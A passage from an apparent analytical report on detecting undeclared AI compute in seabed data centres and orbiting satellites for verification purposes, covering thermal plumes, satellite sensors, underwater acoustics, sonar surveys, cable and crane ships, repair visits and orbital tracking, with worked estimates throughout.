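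Teague and colleagues used this formula to find the slowest current that would hide a large cluster on the seabed. They took 0.3 °C as the largest warming that could pass for natural variation, because the standard deviation of sea-surface temperature is 0.3 to 0.5 °C in the calmer ocean basins. They assumed 200 MW of heat, a plume 100 metres wide and a mixing depth of 10 metres, as might occur in summer when a warm layer lies on top of colder water. The result was

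u = 200,000,000 / (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 m/s

Most coastal currents are faster than that. The plume would also probably be wider than 100 metres, because 75 to 100 modules would cover an estimated 1.7 to 9 hectares. The real warming would therefore probably be smaller, and harder to detect, than these assumptions imply.

The result is quite different in calm water, such as a lake or sheltered inlet. The estimate for this case assumes 150 MW of waste heat, a current of only 0.005 metres per second and a plume 300 metres wide. The water warms by about 0.7 °C if the heat mixes through all 35 metres of depth, and by about 2.4 °C if it stays in the top 10 metres.

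| Case | Heat | Current | Width | Mixing depth | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest current that hides a seabed cluster | 200 MW | 0.17 m/s | 100 m | 10 m | 0.3 °C |
| Same cluster in a faster current | 200 MW | 0.5 m/s | 100 m | 10 m | 0.1 °C |
| Calm water, mixed to the bottom | 150 MW | 0.005 m/s | 300 m | 35 m | 0.7 °C |
| Calm water, warm surface layer | 150 MW | 0.005 m/s | 300 m | 10 m | 2.4 °C |
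| One Panthalassa Ocean-3 node | 30 kW | 0.1 m/s | 8 m | 10 m | 0.001 °C |

The 0.3 °C limit is a reasonable guide but not a hard one, because a data centre stays in the same place and an analyst can average many images of it. If natural variation is 0.4 °C and the plume is 0.1 °C warmer than its surroundings, averaging about 144 independent images would reduce the random error to a third of the signal. The American Landsat satellites would take more than three years to collect that many, even if the sky were always clear. Comparing the plume with the water next to it should work faster, because neighbouring patches of sea tend to warm and cool together.

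Waste heat is also easier to detect around the turn of the tide, when the current slows and warm water can collect near the facility. A tidal current that peaks at 0.5 metres per second is slower than 0.17 metres per second for about a fifth of the time. Each slow period lasts an hour or so, and a satellite would have to pass overhead during it to observe the warm water.

### Outfalls at the surface and at depth

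A floating platform is likely to be much easier to detect by its heat than modules on the seabed. If it pumps 5 cubic metres of seawater a second through its heat exchangers, 100 MW of waste heat will warm that water by 5 °C. Warm water is lighter than cold, so water released at the surface tends to stay there in a thin layer, where infrared sensors can detect it.

Water released at 35 metres mixes with colder water as it rises, and in summer it may never reach the surface. If the bottom water is at 15 °C and the surface at 25 °C, bottom water that the servers have warmed by 3 °C is only at 18 °C, and it will stop rising where the surrounding water has the same density. In winter many shallow seas are mixed from top to bottom, so the heat can reach the surface, but by then it has spread through the whole depth. Teague and colleagues' 10-metre case is therefore close to the worst case for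 a builder trying to stay hidden.

The best-known satellite study of warm water from a power station is *Application of satellite infrared data for mapping of thermal plume contamination* (Ahn, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2006). It used images from 1985 to 2003 to map the plume from Younggwang, a nuclear plant on the west coast of South Korea with an electrical capacity of 5,900 MW. In summer, the plume extended 70 to 100 kilometres south of the plant and was about 2 °C warmer than the surrounding sea. In winter, it extended 50 to 70 kilometres northwest and was 2 to 4 °C warmer. An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Detection of Thermal Plume Signature in and around the Younggwang coastal waters*, reports no plume before the plant started up in 1986.

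Younggwang's plume is a poor guide to what a data centre would produce. A nuclear plant of that size releases about 11 GW of heat, over 100 times as much as a 100 MW cluster, through a single outlet at the surface. Some of the plume's warmth may also have come from the sun, which heats the region's tidal flats. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the ebb tide may have carried warm water from the flats offshore.

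A rough heat balance supports their caution. Warm water loses about 40 watts per square metre to the air for each degree above its normal temperature, though the figure varies with wind and season. At that rate, 11 GW of heat can keep about 140 square kilometres of sea 2 °C warmer. If that plume were 100 kilometres long, it would average only 1.4 kilometres wide. By the same calculation, a 100 MW cluster could keep at most 1.25 square kilometres 2 °C warmer, and less if waves mix the heat downwards.

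Measurements in the water confirm that large plumes can travel far. *Massive cooling water dispersion behavior in a shallow macro-tidal coastal zone* (Suh, 2014) reports temperatures measured at 30 points around a Korean nuclear plant for 15 days. The warm water had spread further than the tide alone would carry it.

### From warm water back to megawatts

To estimate a facility's power from its plume, an analyst has to run the formula backwards:

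P = ρ c u w h ΔT

An infrared image can show the plume's width and, with suitable calibration, its surface temperature, but not its depth, because the infrared light comes from less than the top millimetre of the water. A plume 200 metres wide and 1 °C warmer than the surrounding water, in a current of 0.1 metres per second, carries 80 MW of heat if the warm layer is 1 metre thick and 240 MW if it is 3 metres thick. The analyst would need a model of the local currents or a ship with a thermometer to determine which thickness is right.

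Even measurements at the outlet can leave a large error. According to Ahn and colleagues, the Younggwang power plant used 17 to 19 million tonnes of cooling water a day and warmed it by 6 to 9 °C. Those figures imply 5 to 8 GW of waste heat, well short of the 11 GW expected for the plant's electrical output. *Can hot water discharged from industrial processes enhance the likelihood of waterspouts?* (2026) draws on hourly temperature readings at Rosignano in Italy, where a Solvay chemical plant discharges warm water through a channel, but still finds high uncertainty about how much of the sea surface the discharge warms.

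### Thermal satellites

Satellites that measure heat differ mainly in the wavelengths they record and the size of their pixels. VIIRS, an instrument on American weather satellites, observes the whole planet every day but with large pixels. Landsat has smaller pixels but passes over less often. HotSat-2, owned by the British company SatVu, takes much sharper images of small areas. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported in June that the satellite had entered commercial service.

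The table compares the three. The last column shows how many pixels would fit inside the largest 2 °C plume that a 100 MW cluster could maintain.

| Sensor | Thermal wavelengths (micrometres) | Pixel size | Revisit time | Pixels in 1.25 km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIIRS | Paired bands near 11 and 12, among others | 750 m | Day and night, every day | 2 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Paired bands near 11 and 12 | 100 m | 8 days for the pair | 125 |
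| HotSat-2 | 4.3–4.95 by day, 3.7–4.95 at night | 3.5 m | Daily | About 100,000 |

VIIRS is therefore too coarse for this task unless the cluster is very large. Landsat could record a surface plume if the weather was clear on the right day. HotSat-2 could show the plume's shape in detail, but only if someone had already chosen the spot, so it is much better suited to checking a suspicious platform than to searching for one. UP42's *SatVu*, a data sheet from a company that sells the images, gives the size of a scene as 4.5 by 3.5 kilometres. HotSat-2's predecessor, HotSat-1, could take 200 scenes a day, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). At that rate, one satellite would need a week to cover the 22-kilometre strip of territorial sea along 1,000 kilometres of coast.

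Clouds block all three sensors. SatVu advertises oversight regardless of weather, but an infrared camera cannot provide that, and UP42 supplies a cloud mask with each image.

### Why a sharp image is not a thermometer

HotSat-2 records mid-infrared light, which is good for finding hot objects. A surface at 400 °C, such as the metal of an exhaust stack, emits about 500 times as much light at 4.5 micrometres as a surface at 17 °C. At 11 micrometres, where Landsat and VIIRS measure sea temperature, the ratio is only about 15. A gas turbine on a platform should therefore stand out.

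Measuring the sea to within a fraction of a degree is harder, because water vapour in the air absorbs some of the radiation on its way up. A sensor with a single band cannot distinguish a cool sea under dry air from a warmer one under humid air. Instruments such as VIIRS solve this by measuring at two wavelengths, one of which water vapour absorbs more strongly. The difference between the readings shows how much the air has absorbed. A simple version of the correction is

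sea temperature = a × T₁₁ + b × (T₁₁ − T₁₂) + c

where T₁₁ and T₁₂ are the apparent temperatures at 11 and 12 micrometres, and scientists obtain the constants a, b and c by comparing satellite readings with known sea temperatures. HotSat-2 has no such pair. Reflected sunlight also contaminates the shorter mid-infrared wavelengths by day, which is probably why the satellite records a narrower band in daylight.

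On three days, Ahn and colleagues compared temperatures at Younggwang from the older Landsat satellites, which had one thermal band, with those from weather satellites, which had two. Landsat's temperatures were higher by 1.8, 2.2 and 3 °C, about as much as the warming the researchers were trying to measure. They attributed the difference to the atmosphere, including thin clouds, and to the lack of correction in the Landsat data.

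Teague and colleagues conclude that HotSat-2 does not solve the problem of detecting a seabed cluster, partly because it cannot provide absolute sea temperatures. SatVu's standard images give only a relative scale that starts at the coldest pixel, although UP42 also sells a version calibrated as apparent surface temperature. The lack of absolute temperatures matters more for sizing a cluster than for detecting it. The air within one small scene is usually fairly uniform, so a warm patch can stand out even if every temperature in the image is wrong by the same 2 °C. SatVu's *Thermal Imagery* includes a HotSat-1 image of warm waste water entering the sea at the Ruwais refinery in the United Arab Emirates.

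Averaging pixels could reduce HotSat-1's random noise to well below the signal from a plume 0.3 °C warmer than the surrounding water. ESA lists the satellite's sensitivity as better than 2 °C. A square of 100 by 100 metres contains about 800 pixels, and averaging them would reduce random noise of 2 °C to about 0.07 °C. Averaging would not remove errors that affect all the pixels alike, or reveal a plume that never reaches the surface.

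New satellites may combine some of these strengths. Greece's four Hellenic Fire System satellites each carry mid-infrared and long-wave cameras. They are meant for wildfires, but ESA's *First light from the Hellenic Fire System* (2026) reports their first image also showed thermal patterns across the Aegean Sea.

Aircraft are another option for detecting waste heat at sea. *High-Resolution Mapping of Thermal Effluents in Inland Streams and Coastal Seas* used an infrared camera on a drone to map warm discharges, because satellites often miss the fine detail of complex coastal areas. A foreign state could generally fly such a drone legally over another country's data centre beyond the 12-nautical-mile limit of the territorial sea, but not over one on land.

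### Thermal images of data centres on land

SatVu has published a HotSat-1 image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company did not name the site, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points out that Riot Platforms has a mine in Rockdale that uses 700 MW. The image is probably from 2023, since the satellite failed in December of that year. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports that rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards appear warm where they are in use, which allowed SatVu to distinguish active parts of the campus from dormant ones.

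HotSat-2 has produced similar results at other industrial sites. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), it recorded activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude, and showed an Australian gas plant running at half capacity. UP42's sample image shows a data centre in Abilene, Texas. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says the company's images can show when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it.

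These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, but the basic claim is plausible. Epoch AI also uses thermal images from drones to tell whether data centres are running. Estimating how much power a facility uses from its heat is harder. The 700 MW figure for Rockdale is the mine's reported consumption, and SatVu did not derive it from the thermal image.

Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for sites whose temperature barely changes during the day, because AI chips run constantly. Checking this requires several images a day. SatVu plans a constellation of 10 satellites that could provide up to 20 a day, according to Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer*. A steady temperature would rule out some ordinary factories, but not a bitcoin mine or a chemical plant.

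Thermal images could help determine whether a vessel with generators is selling electricity to the shore or using it on board, which ordinary photographs do not settle. A simple gas turbine puts little heat into the water, so if the electricity goes ashore, there should be no large warm outfall. If computers on board or on the next barge use 100 MW, nearly all of that power should end up as heat in the cooling water. A combined-cycle power ship would be harder to rule out because its steam condensers also release tens of megawatts of heat into the sea, so an analyst would have to know the type of plant before drawing a conclusion.

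## Underwater facilities: sound, seabed surveys and traces of construction

Thermal satellites are poor at finding a cluster on the seabed because most coastal currents dilute its heat before it noticeably warms the surface. Hydrophones are the obvious alternative, since sound carries much further under water than light or radio waves. The cluster may be easier to detect during construction, while ships are carrying the modules out and laying cable to them.

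### Submerged data centres so far

Microsoft put a single rack of servers on the seabed off California in 2015 and, according to Fortune (2016), ran it for 105 days. Microsoft's *Project Natick* describes a second capsule, off Orkney in Scotland, that held 864 servers and drew 240 kW. Those servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. Microsoft still dropped the idea, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* quotes Microsoft's head of cloud operations as saying, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world."

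Wang and Chen (2025) report in *Data hubs advance digital economy* that Highlander finished the first phase of its Hainan site in November 2023, added an AI computing centre in February 2025 and plans 100 modules in all. Each module has 24 racks and room for up to 500 servers, according to the German research institute MERICS.

Highlander's Shanghai facility, about 10 kilometres offshore, is only partly submerged. Its servers are in a 1,950-ton underwater cabin, and its power equipment is on a steel platform that rises 32 metres above the sea, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026). Breakbulk News' *World's First Wind Powered Underwater Data Centre Goes Live Off Shanghai* (2026) gives the servers' depth as 10 metres, while the Chinese news site Seetao gives it as about 35 metres.

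| Facility | Depth | Power | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natick phase 1, California | About 10 m | One rack | August to late 2015 |
| Natick phase 2, Orkney | 36 m | 240 kW | June 2018 to July 2020 |
| Highlander, Hainan | About 35 m | Undisclosed | First commercial module 2023, second 2025 |
| Highlander, Shanghai | 10 m or 35 m | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned | Trial operation February 2026, full operation May |

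Running 100,000 H100s takes 150 to 200 MW, which is 65 to 87 times the power the Shanghai facility was using in May. Teague and colleagues assume a builder would divide this load among 75 to 100 modules of 2 MW each, but they acknowledge that no independently verified underwater module has reached that power.

Some planned underwater data centres come closer to the scale of a large compute facility. The American company DeepGreen has applied for preliminary permits for two sites, according to TechSpot's *Underwater data centers are heading for waters that endangered whales call home* (2026). The larger, in Cook Inlet, Alaska, would have 66 modules and 100 MW of tidal power. A preliminary permit does not authorise construction. Seetao reports that Highlander's subsidiary HiCloud wants to build up to 500 MW of wind-powered underwater data centres. The South Korean city of Ulsan is also testing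 underwater data centres, with a budget that runs to 2030 (TechRadar's *South Korea just sank $37 million into an underwater data center*).

### Why light and radar do not reach the modules

A satellite can photograph a module at a depth of 35 metres only if sunlight reaches the module and returns to the surface, a distance of 70 metres through water. If the water removes a tenth of the light in every metre, as fairly clear coastal water might, less than a thousandth remains after the round trip. The loss is far greater where the water carries a lot of sediment, as in the sea off Shanghai.

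Radar does worse because salt water conducts electricity and absorbs the microwaves from a satellite like Sentinel-1 within a few millimetres. SAR images sometimes reveal sandbanks, because the shape of the bottom alters the currents and waves above it. Teague and colleagues think a data centre would probably not disturb the surface enough to be visible this way.

### How loud a cluster would be

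The steadiest sound from a submerged data centre comes from its transformers. The magnetic field in a transformer's iron core peaks twice in each cycle of the current, and the core flexes slightly each time. This produces a hum at 100 or 120 hertz, with weaker tones at multiples of that frequency. Nitrogen-filled modules also have fans, but Teague and colleagues based their estimate on the transformers, which both types of module need.

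Engineers measure underwater sound in decibels (dB) relative to a pressure of 1 micropascal and describe a source by its level at 1 metre. Every 10 dB is a tenfold change in power. Teague and colleagues started from an American industry standard for transformer noise in air and converted it in four steps.

| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One transformer in air, weighted for human hearing | | 60–61 dB |
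| Remove the weighting, which understates low tones | +12 to +19 dB | 72–80 dB |
| Convert from air to water | +61 to +62 dB | 133–142 dB |
| Allow for losses through the hull | −15 to −25 dB | 108–127 dB |
| Add 75 to 100 modules together | +19 to +20 dB | 127–147 dB |

The estimated uncertainty is 15 dB either way. None of the steps uses a recording of a working module, and the losses through the hull could be quite different in a real design. In the one public observation, Microsoft wrote that shrimp near its first capsule made more noise than the data centre. This is of little help because the capsule held a single rack, and shrimp are loud mainly at much higher frequencies than a transformer.

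### How far the hum would carry

Sound weakens as it spreads. In shallow water, the surface and the seabed confine it to a layer, so it fades more slowly than it would in open water. Teague and colleagues used a common approximation for this case:

received level = source level − 15 log₁₀(r)

where r is the distance in metres. A hydrophone can detect the tone while the received level is above the background noise. They set this threshold at 75 dB, assuming that the listener filters out everything except a band about 1 hertz wide around the tone. The quietest cluster in their range can then lose 52 dB before it disappears, and the loudest 72 dB:

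r = 10^(52/15) ≈ 3 km

r = 10^(72/15) ≈ 60 km

They adopt 5 to 20 kilometres as a working range because sound travelling many kilometres through water 35 metres deep loses energy each time it strikes the bottom. That loss explains why they lowered the upper figure, but not why they raised the lower one. A quiet cluster might be audible only within 3 kilometres or less.

An error of 15 dB in the source level, which Teague and colleagues consider possible, would also change the detection range tenfold. Background noise affects the range just as much. *Anthropogenic and natural sources of ambient noise in the ocean* (Hildebrand, 2009) found that human activity, chiefly commercial shipping, dominates ocean noise between 10 and 500 hertz, a band that includes the transformer tone. The threshold of 75 dB comes from Hildebrand's figures for a deep-water site, and coastal water is generally noisier.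 If the background were 10 dB louder, a detection range of 20 kilometres would shrink to about 4.

Teague and colleagues cite a source level of 156 dB for an offshore wind turbine, which would make one turbine 9 to 29 dB louder than the whole cluster. The figure comes from *How loud is the underwater noise from operating offshore wind turbines?* (Tougaard, Hermannsen and Madsen, 2020), which pools 46 measurements and estimates that a 1 MW turbine in a wind of 10 metres per second produces 109 dB at 100 metres. The paper adds 47 dB to get the level at 1 metre, because the sound in its data fell by 23.7 dB for each tenfold increase in distance. The gentler slope that Teague and colleagues use for the cluster would add only 30 dB, giving 139 dB for the turbine. When both are calculated with that slope, one small turbine is roughly as loud as 75 to 100 data centre modules.

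The steeper slope also casts doubt on the detection range. If the cluster's hum faded by 23.7 dB per tenfold distance, it would drop below the threshold somewhere between 160 metres and 1.1 kilometres. Tougaard and colleagues measured within about a kilometre of the turbines, so their data are weak evidence about losses at 10 kilometres. But they also modelled a farm of 81 turbines and found that it would raise the total noise level only within a few kilometres, even in very quiet water. A listener tuned to a single tone can detect it from farther away, because most of the background noise lies at other frequencies, but 20 kilometres still looks optimistic.

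### Deep-ocean arrays

The US Navy built the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of hydrophone arrays on the seabed, to track Soviet submarines. SOSUS is badly suited to finding an underwater data centre, even though a data centre seems an easier target than a submarine because it stays in one place, runs all the time and is not designed to be quiet.

The network relies on a layer of the deep ocean in which sound travels more slowly than in the water above or below. At middle latitudes the centre of this layer is 600 to 1,200 metres down. Sound leaving the layer bends back towards it, so it can cross an ocean basin without touching the surface or the bottom. Most of the hum from a cluster 35 metres down would not enter this layer. It would bounce between the surface and the seabed, and much of it would fade on the continental shelf.

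A cluster's sound is also very faint for such a system. Teague and colleagues report that SOSUS can detect a source of less than 1 watt at several hundred kilometres. A source level of 127 to 147 dB corresponds to only 0.04 to 4 milliwatts of sound, although the facility uses 150 megawatts or more.

A listener would therefore need sensors near the site. An aircraft or ship could drop sonobuoys, which are floating hydrophones that send their data back by radio. The American DIFAR sonobuoy works for up to eight hours and measures the direction of a sound, so two can locate a source by crossing their bearings. Research moorings already in the water could record for much longer, but they would help only if they happened to be close enough.

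### Identifying the source

According to Teague and colleagues, an analyst would have to distinguish a data centre's hum from that of ships, wind farms and other electrical equipment by the pattern of the higher tones, whether the source ever moves, and whether anyone has declared an installation there. The analyst could not establish all of this with a single hydrophone.

An observer could also compare the hum at sea with the electricity grid's frequency, recorded on land. That frequency varies slightly from moment to moment, and the hum of transformers connected to the grid varies with it. A match would rule out ships, whose generators run independently, but not wind farms or pumping stations.

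Wind turbines are also likely to stand near a data centre. Highlander's Shanghai modules are beside turbines, between two phases of an offshore wind farm, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *World's first underwater data center drives sustainable computing* (2026). At a distance of 10 kilometres, an error of 5 degrees in a bearing shifts the estimated position by almost 900 metres. The turbines in Tougaard and colleagues' model are only 500 metres apart, so a listener could easily attribute the data centre's hum to the wrong structure.

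Side-scan sonar gives much better evidence. It sends pulses of sound to both sides as it moves, and a computer assembles the echoes into a picture of the seabed. Steel cylinders return strong echoes and cast sharp acoustic shadows. A big cluster would cover less than 10 hectares, so a small robotic submarine could image it in a few passes. Few other things on the seabed would look like dozens of identical cylinders in rows with cables running between them.

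The same vehicle would search slowly. If it moved at 2 metres per second and imaged a strip 200 metres wide, it would cover about 35 square kilometres a day. Surveying the territorial sea along 1,000 kilometres of coast, about 22,000 square kilometres, would take it nearly two years. Observers would need a fleet of vehicles or, more realistically, a tip from another source about where to look.

Sonar also gives only a rough idea of capacity. Natick's 12-metre capsule drew 240 kW, whereas Teague and colleagues assume 2 MW for a future module, so eighty cylinders on a sonar image might draw between 19 and 160 MW. The image would not show whether they contained AI chips or ordinary storage servers.

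### Listening inside the territorial sea

A coastal state's territorial sea extends 22 kilometres from a baseline, which usually follows the shore but can run between headlands or islands. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage through these waters. Passage stops being innocent if the ship surveys the area or collects information in a way that prejudices the state's security. Submarines must travel on the surface. Dropping sonobuoys or launching a survey vehicle there without the coastal state's consent would be unlawful.

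Teague and colleagues conclude that most useful sensor positions would lie inside this limit. Some clusters would be exceptions, such as one 10 kilometres off a straight coast, which is only 12 kilometres from the boundary. By their formula, a hydrophone at the boundary would detect this cluster if its source level were at least 136 dB, near the middle of their range. Foreign navies commonly operate beyond the limit, although some coastal states, including China, object to military surveys in the wider economic zone.

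Secret operations inside the limit would be risky because the coastal state could watch for unfamiliar ships with radar and AIS, and could detect the vehicle by the pings of its side-scan sonar. Teague and colleagues argue that heavy-handed protection would attract suspicion, as would refusing a treaty clause that allowed hydrophones or seabed surveys. The point about refusal is fair, but exclusion zones are weaker evidence because states also declare them around wind farms, cables and naval ranges.

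### Shipyards and cable ships

Fourteen to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the pressure hulls for a data centre. The French submarine maker Naval Group has already led the construction of one underwater data centre, Microsoft's second capsule. Analysts already use satellite images to follow the output of submarine yards, so they could also look for an unexplained series of steel cylinders.

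A module at 35 metres does not need a hull as strong as a submarine's, because the water pressure there is only about 3.5 atmospheres above the air pressure at the surface, far less than a submarine has to withstand. *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a port-engineering company, CCCC Third Harbor Engineering, built the Shanghai facility. The American firm Subsea Cloud proposes to fill its modules with liquid at the same pressure as the sea, which would further reduce the strength they need. The pool of possible builders is therefore probably much larger than 20 to 30 yards, and watching only submarine yards could miss the work.

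The cable is a more promising bottleneck. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cable, and Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables a large cluster would need. A few known companies operate most of these ships. The ships carry AIS beacons, and radar could still detect one that had switched its beacon off.

Following cable-laying ships is easier than working out what their cables are for. The ships spend much of their time connecting wind farms, so a cable to a data centre beside a wind farm would look like part of the same job. Some designs might not need a power cable from shore. DeepGreen's Alaskan site would generate its electricity from 330 to 350 tidal turbines, but installing that many would itself be conspicuous.

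Placing the modules also takes time at the surface. For the Shanghai facility, contractors carried the cabin 220 kilometres to the site, where a crane vessel lowered it onto steel piles at 0.1 metres a minute. Smaller modules take less time; Microsoft, for example, deployed its first capsule in a day. The Sentinel-1 satellites pass about every six days, so they would probably miss a job that short. But to place a cluster of 75 to 100 modules at one a day, a crane vessel would work on the same patch of sea for roughly three months, and the satellites would record it there a dozen times or more.

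All of this evidence depends on when monitoring began. Teague and colleagues acknowledge that a cable laid earlier would leave nothing for observers to notice. Analysts who suspected a site could still search archived Sentinel images and AIS data for a crane vessel that stayed unusually long. But the archives have gaps, and nobody can go back and order the sharper images that would show what the crane was lifting.

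### Repair visits

Maintenance could expose a cluster even if its construction went unnoticed. Teague and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from Meta's training run for the largest version of its Llama 3 language model. In 54 days, a cluster of 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Many repairs are manual, such as reseating a transceiver (the part that converts electrical signals to light) or cleaning dust off a fibre. Nobody can do this inside a sealed module on the seabed. According to MERICS, Highlander's Hainan design may require lifting the whole module, and satellites can detect a crane vessel at work.

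However, an interruption does not always require a repair visit. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports that only three of the interruptions needed significant manual intervention, and software handled the rest. Broken parts still need replacing eventually, but the job can continue on spare machines in the meantime.

For a rough estimate of the spare capacity needed, suppose that one interruption in ten permanently disabled a server with eight chips. Meta's cluster would have lost about 340 chips in 54 days, or 2 per cent of the total, and would lose about 14 per cent in a year. An operator with 15 per cent more chips than it needed could train for a year without sending a ship. If every interruption disabled a server, the loss would be 20 per cent in 54 days, and the plan would fail.

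Natick's low failure rate suggests that sealed modules may need fewer spares than this. But its servers had no graphics processors, and Teague and colleagues point out that a nitrogen atmosphere does not prevent optical faults, arguably the most serious reliability problem in a big training cluster. They expect a determined state to manage with heavy redundancy, but with long delays.

Easier repairs would also weaken the argument. According to The Working Waterfront, a newspaper in Maine, DeepGreen's application describes docking cradles that act as electrical sockets on the seabed. Crews could presumably swap a module in such a cradle faster than they could disconnect and lift a conventional one. This would shorten each visit, but a ship would still have to come. Robots that could reseat cables inside a sealed hull would make many visits unnecessary.

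The ships would eventually return to replace old chips. Operators design sealed modules to stay underwater for three to five years, so an operator replacing a cluster of 75 to 100 modules in rotation would lift between 15 and 33 a year, or one every 11 to 24 days. A state that wanted only one or two training runs could leave the modules where they were. Routine maintenance at a neighbouring wind farm would not explain any lifts well, because it relies mostly on small crew boats and only occasionally on a heavy crane.

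## Finding and tracking compute satellites

Satellites are much easier to detect than modules on the seabed. They reach orbit on rockets whose exhaust glows brightly in the infrared, and once in orbit, the satellites pass within range of other countries' radars several times a day. It is harder to tell whether a satellite carries AI chips and which satellites belong to the same cluster.

### Projects in orbit and on paper

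The AI hardware publicly known to have been launched by December 2026 would fit in a small room. The American start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one H100 in November 2025. It has since applied to launch up to 88,000 satellites, and it raised another $250 million in August, according to Jewett (2026), in *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*. In China, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. They said each satellite could perform 744 trillion operations a second. An H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so if the figures are comparable, the 12 satellites together have less computing power than five H100s.

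On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch a constellation of up to a million satellites, called Starmind. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033 and half the constellation by November 2038, and has until November 2040 to launch the rest. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds a deadline of 2035 for the first 10 per cent.

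In a 29 May letter to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) divided the constellation into six groups at altitudes from 550 to 1,002 kilometres. Four of the groups still need an approved plan for limiting debris (GeekRadar, *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit*, 2026). The two groups below 600 kilometres can hold up to 199,880 satellites.

| Project | Status in December 2026 | Planned size | Planned orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
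| Starcloud | One satellite launched in November 2025 | Up to 88,000 | Sun-synchronous |
| Three-Body, China | 12 satellites launched in May 2025 | 2,800 | Low Earth orbit |
| SpaceX Starmind | Authorised, first launch planned for 2027 | Up to 1,000,000 | 550–1,002 km, near 30° or sun-synchronous |
| Google Suncatcher | Two prototypes planned for 2027 | 81 in the published cluster design | 650 km, sun-synchronous |
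| Blue Origin Project Sunrise | Application filed in March 2026 | Up to 51,600 | 500–1,800 km, sun-synchronous |

The first Starmind satellites are to carry an Nvidia system with 72 graphics processors, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (2026). Jewett (2026) reports in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* that Google has booked a launch for Suncatcher on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket. Chinese state media have announced plans for space-based AI data centres within five years and, according to Newsweek, an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

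### From launch to catalogue

The first sign of a new satellite is the heat of its rocket. The United States keeps infrared satellites in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, to warn of missile attack, and these also detect space launches once the rocket has climbed above the clouds. Russia and China have warning satellites too. A rocket takes eight or nine minutes to reach low orbit. Analysts can follow its exhaust to work out the launch site, time and heading, which together give the approximate plane of the orbit.

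Radar operators then know roughly where and when to look. The delay of the radar echo gives the satellite's distance, the angle of the beam gives its direction, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar. An orbit has six unknowns, three for position and three for velocity. One pass of a few minutes yields hundreds of measurements, and a computer adjusts the six numbers until the calculated path fits the measurements as closely as possible.

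The first estimate of the orbit is rough because the radar has followed the satellite over only a short arc. If the estimated altitude is wrong by 100 metres, the satellite will be about 14 kilometres from its predicted position a day later. A second and third pass remove most of this error. The US Space Force then gives the object a catalogue number and publishes its orbit on Space-Track.org, unless the United States keeps that orbit secret.

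Matching catalogue numbers to owners can take longer. Starcloud's satellite shared its rocket with more than a dozen others, and radar tracking of the small objects released in such a launch doesn't show which one contains the H100.

Trackers have plenty of time to find new satellites in a large constellation before they reach their working altitude. SpaceX typically checks new Starlink satellites for one to three days and then takes 15 to 17 days to raise them, according to its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing to the FCC. It also publishes their predicted positions about once an hour. The satellites continue to manoeuvre routinely after that, and SpaceX reports an average of about 40 manoeuvres per satellite in 2025. A foreign tracker without the company's data would notice a manoeuvre when the satellite arrived early or late for its next pass,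 and would then have to determine the orbit again.

### The limits of radar and telescopes

A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the satellite, so the energy reaching each square metre falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return. The two losses multiply, and the received power falls with the fourth power of distance:

P_r = P_t G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

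- P_r is the power received and P_t the power transmitted
- G is the gain of the antenna, a measure of how tightly it focuses the beam
- λ is the wavelength
- σ is the satellite's radar cross-section, the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo
- R is the distance.

Doubling a satellite's distance cuts its radar echo to a sixteenth. A satellite in geostationary orbit is 60 times as far away as one 600 kilometres overhead, so its echo is about 13 million times weaker.

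Distance weakens the signal much less for telescopes than for radar. Sunlight is equally strong at all these altitudes, so the light weakens with distance only between the satellite and the telescope. Over the same 60-fold increase in distance, the satellite's brightness falls by a factor of 3,600. Surveillance networks therefore rely mainly on radar for low orbits and on telescopes for high ones.

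A ground-based telescope also needs a dark sky and a sunlit satellite. In the middle of the night, a satellite 600 kilometres overhead is usually in the Earth's shadow, so observers can photograph low satellites mainly shortly after dusk and shortly before dawn. The sun-synchronous orbits that suit computing best also suit telescopes, because they follow the line between day and night, where the satellites stay in sunlight while the ground below is in twilight.

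| Network | Smallest object it can usually track |
|---|---|
| US Space Surveillance Network | About 10 cm in low orbit, about 1 m in geostationary orbit |
| US Space Fence radar, Kwajalein Atoll | Less than 10 cm in low orbit |
| LeoLabs, a commercial radar network | About 10 cm, with newer radars designed for 2 cm |
| GRAVES, a French military radar | About 1 m, up to an altitude of 1,000 km |

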